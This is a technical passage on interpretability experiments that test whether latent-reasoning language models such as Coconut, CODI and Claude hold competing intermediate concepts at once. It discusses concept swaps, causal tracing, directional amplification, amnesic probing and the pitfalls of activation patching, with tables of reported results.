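The last column depends on the assumption about speed, which may be wrong because a network with many layers may follow several links in one pass. The researcher should therefore repeat the late-evidence test with a state from a puzzle in which dax links only to wug. If the model recovers just as quickly from that state, it didn't need a stored zug.

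Replacement comes closest to testing parallel development because it predicts that a specific name will appear, one the model would otherwise have no reason to reach. If gorple and blicket both appear at the next step, the model has followed links from two names in the same pass. Erasure can only make something disappear, and general damage to the state could do the same. Late evidence tests whether zug is still available, so a model that follows one branch at a time could do fairly well by storing zug for later.

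Even this result could mislead in two ways. First, the vector for fep might already contain some gorple, so the model wouldn't have to follow the link. To rule this out, the researcher can insert the same vector into puzzles where fep links to different names and check that the result changes accordingly. Second, the model might be able to develop two branches when a researcher supplies them, but never hold two without intervention. The researcher therefore also needs a readout that finds zug in the unedited state and an erasure test that shows plim depends on zug.

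The blog post that examined Zhu and colleagues' trained network on individual graphs came close to this design, because its author added an unreachable node to a latent step. A complete test would also remove a real candidate and check whether the remaining branch continued unchanged.

### Swapping one concept for another

In the hand-built network, replacing zug with fep is easy because their directions are perpendicular. In most models they overlap. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* deals with this by using the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word a direction in the hidden state. If $v_s$ is the direction of the word to take out, $v_t$ is the direction of the word to put in, and $V$ is the matrix with these two as its columns, the swap is

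$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the coefficients that best approximate the state $h$ as a combination of the two directions, and $\sigma$ swaps these coefficients. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both directions doesn't change.

Suppose the direction for zug is (1, 0, 0), the direction for fep is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the third number in the state encodes wug. The state (1, 0, 2) then contains zug and wug but no fep. Its inner product with the fep direction is 0.6, which wrongly suggests that fep is present. The pseudoinverse correctly gives 1 for zug and 0 for fep. After the swap, the state is (0.6, 0.8, 2), which contains fep and the original amount of wug.

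Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps on Anthropic's Claude models. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each required one unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

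Another possibility is that the "ant" direction contains some of the answer "6". If so, swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers should work at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have used "ant" to work out the number of legs.

This is good evidence that the model uses the concept, and it has the same form as the replacement test, in which researchers insert a new concept and its consequence appears in the output. But "spider" was the only candidate in that prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can use one unspoken concept but doesn't show whether it could use two at once.

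Researchers have found something similar in the latent steps of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B, using arithmetic problems with two intermediate results. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and each member then recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed the first result at the third latent vector and the second at the fifth.

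To test whether the model used these results, the researchers replaced each vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate result and fell if they had a different one. The researchers then changed only the fifth vector and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For example, changing the second result from 16 to 20 should make the answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the expected new answer in only a minority of cases, but much more often than when a random vector replaced the fifth one. The effect may have been limited because the question still implied the original answer.

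The model therefore uses numbers stored in these vectors. But 8 and 16 are successive results in one solution, not rival hypotheses. To test whether the model holds several hypotheses at once, the experiment would need a problem with two plausible values for the same intermediate result, and an edit that changes only one of them.

### Rival candidates in ordinary language models

The best evidence about hypotheses that truly compete comes from language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They used this approximation to form hypotheses about how the model works, then tested them on the original model.

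One couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. They also suppressed the features for both words and added "green" at different positions in the text, but this changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

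Two candidates were present at one position, and the model used "habit" when the researchers removed "rabbit". This resembles the late-evidence test, except that the researchers removed the stronger candidate directly instead of supplying evidence against it. The model may have kept "habit" available, or it may have chosen it anew from the rhyme, since the features for words that rhyme with "it" were still active. Suppressing "habit" while leaving "rabbit" alone would help show whether "habit" had any effect while "rabbit" was the stronger candidate. The experiment does not show that the model had begun to plan a line for each ending.

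It is also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they consider their method informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This result shows how easily a researcher can install a plan, but not how often the model holds two plans at once. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models.

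Sentences with two possible readings test more directly whether a model uses both candidates. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill could be what the politician signed, and the next token might be a comma. The bill could also be the subject of the next clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was law" with the comma left out, and the next word might be "was". In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for features that made one continuation or the other more likely in two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b.

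They scored each feature by estimating how much setting it to zero would change the gap between the two continuations' probabilities. Most of the influential features supported one reading, but some supported the other. Strengthening and weakening selected features also changed which reading the model's prediction favoured. Both readings therefore influenced the prediction at the same time. This is the clearest of these cases of a model using several candidates at once.

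However, the features only push the model's next-word prediction in opposite directions, which a model could do without working out how the sentence would continue under each reading. The features that Hanna and Mueller identified in Pythia-70m also did not fully account for the model's preference. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce that preference exactly, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other.

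Hanna and Mueller also examined what happens when later words settle a sentence's meaning. The models didn't repair their earlier representation or produce new grammatical features by reanalysing the sentence. They also didn't reuse the earlier features when answering follow-up questions about it. A model can therefore give weight to two readings without returning to the less favoured one when the evidence changes, so passing one of these tests is little evidence that it would pass the other.

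### Restoring and amplifying latent steps

For Coconut itself, the most thorough interventions come from Aswal and colleagues. Their causal tracing uses three runs. The clean run solves the original problem, the corrupted run solves a partner problem with a different answer, and the patched run is a corrupted run into which they copy selected hidden states from the clean one. They then measure how far the output moves back towards the clean run:

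$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{patched})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{corrupted})}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch restores the clean output completely, and 0 means that it has no effect. The table shows the recovery implied by their average divergences for models based on GPT-2:

| Model and task | All positions in the question restored | All latent steps restored |
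|---|---|---|
| Coconut, ProsQA | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Coconut with mixed stages, ProsQA | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Coconut, GSM8k | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Coconut with mixed stages, GSM8k | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CODI, GSM8k | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Pause-as-thought, GSM8k | 0.54 | 0.43 |

On arithmetic, the latent steps can shift the model's output a long way back towards the original answer, even though the question now describes a different problem. They have almost no effect on ProsQA, which agrees with the finding that fine-tuned models don't need their latent steps there.

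The ProsQA test is rather harsh because the partner problem usually has different names. If a latent step contains "blicket" but the question now offers two other options, the model may have no way to use that name. A partner problem with the same names and one changed link would be fairer. The pause-as-thought model has no feedback between latent steps, so a high recovery there shows only that the hidden states at those positions matter.

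Aswal and colleagues next asked whether a small part of each latent step has more influence than the rest. For many problems, they calculated how much small changes to the latent step would affect the loss on the right answer. They identified the few directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. On ProsQA, Coconut had about 12 such directions out of 768, and on GSM8k about 127. They removed these directions from the latent steps and, as a control, the same number of random ones.

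| Model and task | Normal accuracy | Sensitive directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, ProsQA | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CODI, ProsQA | 80.4% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, GSM8k | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| CODI, GSM8k | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |

For Coconut on GSM8k, removing the sensitive directions did nearly as much damage as removing the latent steps altogether, while removing random directions did very little. On ProsQA neither had any effect. But when Aswal and colleagues amplified the same directions instead, the ProsQA answers did begin to change. Each cell shows the share of Coconut's answers that flipped:

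| Amplification | ProsQA, sensitive | ProsQA, random | GSM8k, sensitive | GSM8k, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 79.9% |
| 25 times | 2.4% | 0.3% | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| 50 times | 17.2% | 0.3% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| 100 times | 34.4% | 1.2% | 85.7% | 85.4% |

They conclude that latent steps vary in how much influence they have, rather than being either used or bypassed. The ProsQA result does show that these particular directions matter. A latent step's component along them is normally only 2.6% of the step's length, whereas its component along 12 random directions would average about 12%. Amplifying the random directions by the same factor therefore moved the state much further, yet it flipped far fewer answers.

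However, amplifying the sensitive directions 100 times makes the whole latent step nearly three times as long as usual. A changed answer on ProsQA therefore shows only that researchers can steer the state with a change this large. The model may not respond to these directions when it solves a problem without intervention. The experiment also doesn't identify what the directions represent. They could encode wug and zug, the final answer, or something unrelated to either.

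The same is true of the edits in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Each edit changed the vector at an early latent step but kept its length. One turned the vector towards a state that supports the answer, and the other moved it in the direction that made the correct answer more likely.

| Intervention | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Turn an early step towards an answer-supporting state | 21.5% |
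| Move an early step in the direction that favours the answer | 24.1% |
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7% |
| Keep the first latent step and remove the rest | 8.7% |
| Insert all latent steps from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues describe the early steps as causal hubs that contain a transferable plan. But the edits flipped about twice as many answers as removing every latent step did, so much of the edits' effect must come from the information they added. An edit that uses the answer to choose its direction can push a model towards that answer even if the original step contained nothing about it. The comparison also lacks random edits of equal size. If the latent steps contained a transferable plan, inserting a full set of them into another problem should have changed more than 2.5% of answers.

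### Removing too little or too much

Erasing a candidate such as zug is difficult. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. The researcher then checks whether the model's predictions change. Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in 2022 that such methods can leave part of the property behind and also destroy other information the model needs.

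Both problems could arise at the Rex fork. Later layers might recover zug from a nonlinear pattern that linear probes can't detect, so zug would seem to have no role even after the erasure. Or the directions for wug and zug might overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, removing the zug direction also shortens the wug component by 20%. Blicket might then weaken too, and the two branches could seem to depend on each other.

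To check for incomplete removal, the researcher can train a new, more flexible probe for zug on the edited states. To check for excessive removal, the researcher can run the probe for wug before and after the edit, and compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The random edit should also move the state by the same distance. In the experiments by Aswal and colleagues, amplifying random directions five times flipped 39.7% of ProsQA answers in the mixed-stage Coconut model, compared with 2.0% for the sensitive directions. The random directions probably contained about three times as much of the state's length, which would help explain the difference. Putting zug back should also restore plim. If it doesn't, the edit has damaged something else.

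A network can also replace what the researcher removes, a problem that also arises when removing whole latent steps. The question still contains zug, and earlier latent steps may too. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by clamping, or holding a chosen part of the state at a fixed value in all later layers and positions. They split each unspoken concept into a part that the Jacobian lens can read and a remainder. Swapping only the remainder changed 28% of answers. When they also clamped the readable part at its original value, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the effect had come from later layers rebuilding the readable part. At the Rex fork, the researcher could hold zug at zero throughout the next pass and leave plim free to appear.

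The CODI experiment instead removed the competing information from the question. The researchers averaged the question's hidden states over 50 versions of each problem with different numbers, which preserved the question's structure but blurred the numbers. The model then hardly ever answered correctly. Restoring its latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averages from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while averages from problems with different results didn't help.

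### Patches that work through a dormant route

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that a patch along a single direction can change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the model has read about wug and −1 when it has read about zug, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but later layers would choose zug if it ever became negative. The wug state is (1, 0) and the zug state is (−1, 0). A researcher patches the wug state only along the direction (1, 1), moving it until its projection onto that direction matches the zug state's. The result is (0, −1). The second number is now negative, so the model chooses zug.

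The diagonal direction combines a component that carries information about the choice between wug and zug with another that produces the patch's effect on the output. These components are unconnected when the model runs normally, so the patch can make it seem that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent the choice when it does not.

Copying the entire zug state exposes the problem. The state becomes (−1, 0), and the output doesn't change because the second number is still 0. A patch along one direction is therefore suspect if it has a larger effect than a patch of the whole state. The researcher can also split the direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that affects them, then patch only along the part that affects them. In this example, that patch would do nothing, because the second number is the same in both states.

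The sensitive directions that Aswal and colleagues found on ProsQA could belong to such a route. The model answered just as well without them, but amplifying them had a large effect. Strong amplification can also have side effects. In the Llama version of pause-as-thought, almost no answers changed until the amplification reached 100, when the number of changed answers jumped. The researchers suggest that the unnatural state may have caused this.

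The simplest way to stay within the normal range is to use parts of real states. For the replacement test, the researcher can take fep from a puzzle in which it is a true candidate, insert it at the strength it had there, and check that the edited state is no further from real latent steps than those steps are from one another. Replacing zug gradually also helps. If the model develops whatever names the state contains, gorple should strengthen and plim should weaken as fep replaces zug.

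The change need not be smooth, however. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions within ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions closely. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. A sudden change from plim to gorple would therefore be compatible with normal processing. A state that produces neither name at intermediate strengths would suggest that the edit has disrupted the model.

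### Readable names that do nothing

A name that can be read from a representation does not necessarily have a role in what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in different languages and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks.

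The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and had little effect on the other two. The model must also have represented the language in another form, which it used to write the continuation.

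If the researchers had tested only the continuation, they couldn't have told whether the word "Spanish" had no role in that task or whether their edit had failed. Edits often fail: in another experiment, they replaced countries, months, animals or number words across 16 types of question, and the answer changed as expected in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most of the failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected, so the edit may have missed the form in which the model stored them.

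A researcher who erases zug and sees no change in plim can't tell whether the edit failed or the model isn't using zug. One way to find out is to make the same edit in a puzzle where zug is the only route to the target. If plim or the answer changes in that puzzle but not at the fork, the edit works, and the model isn't using zug at the fork.
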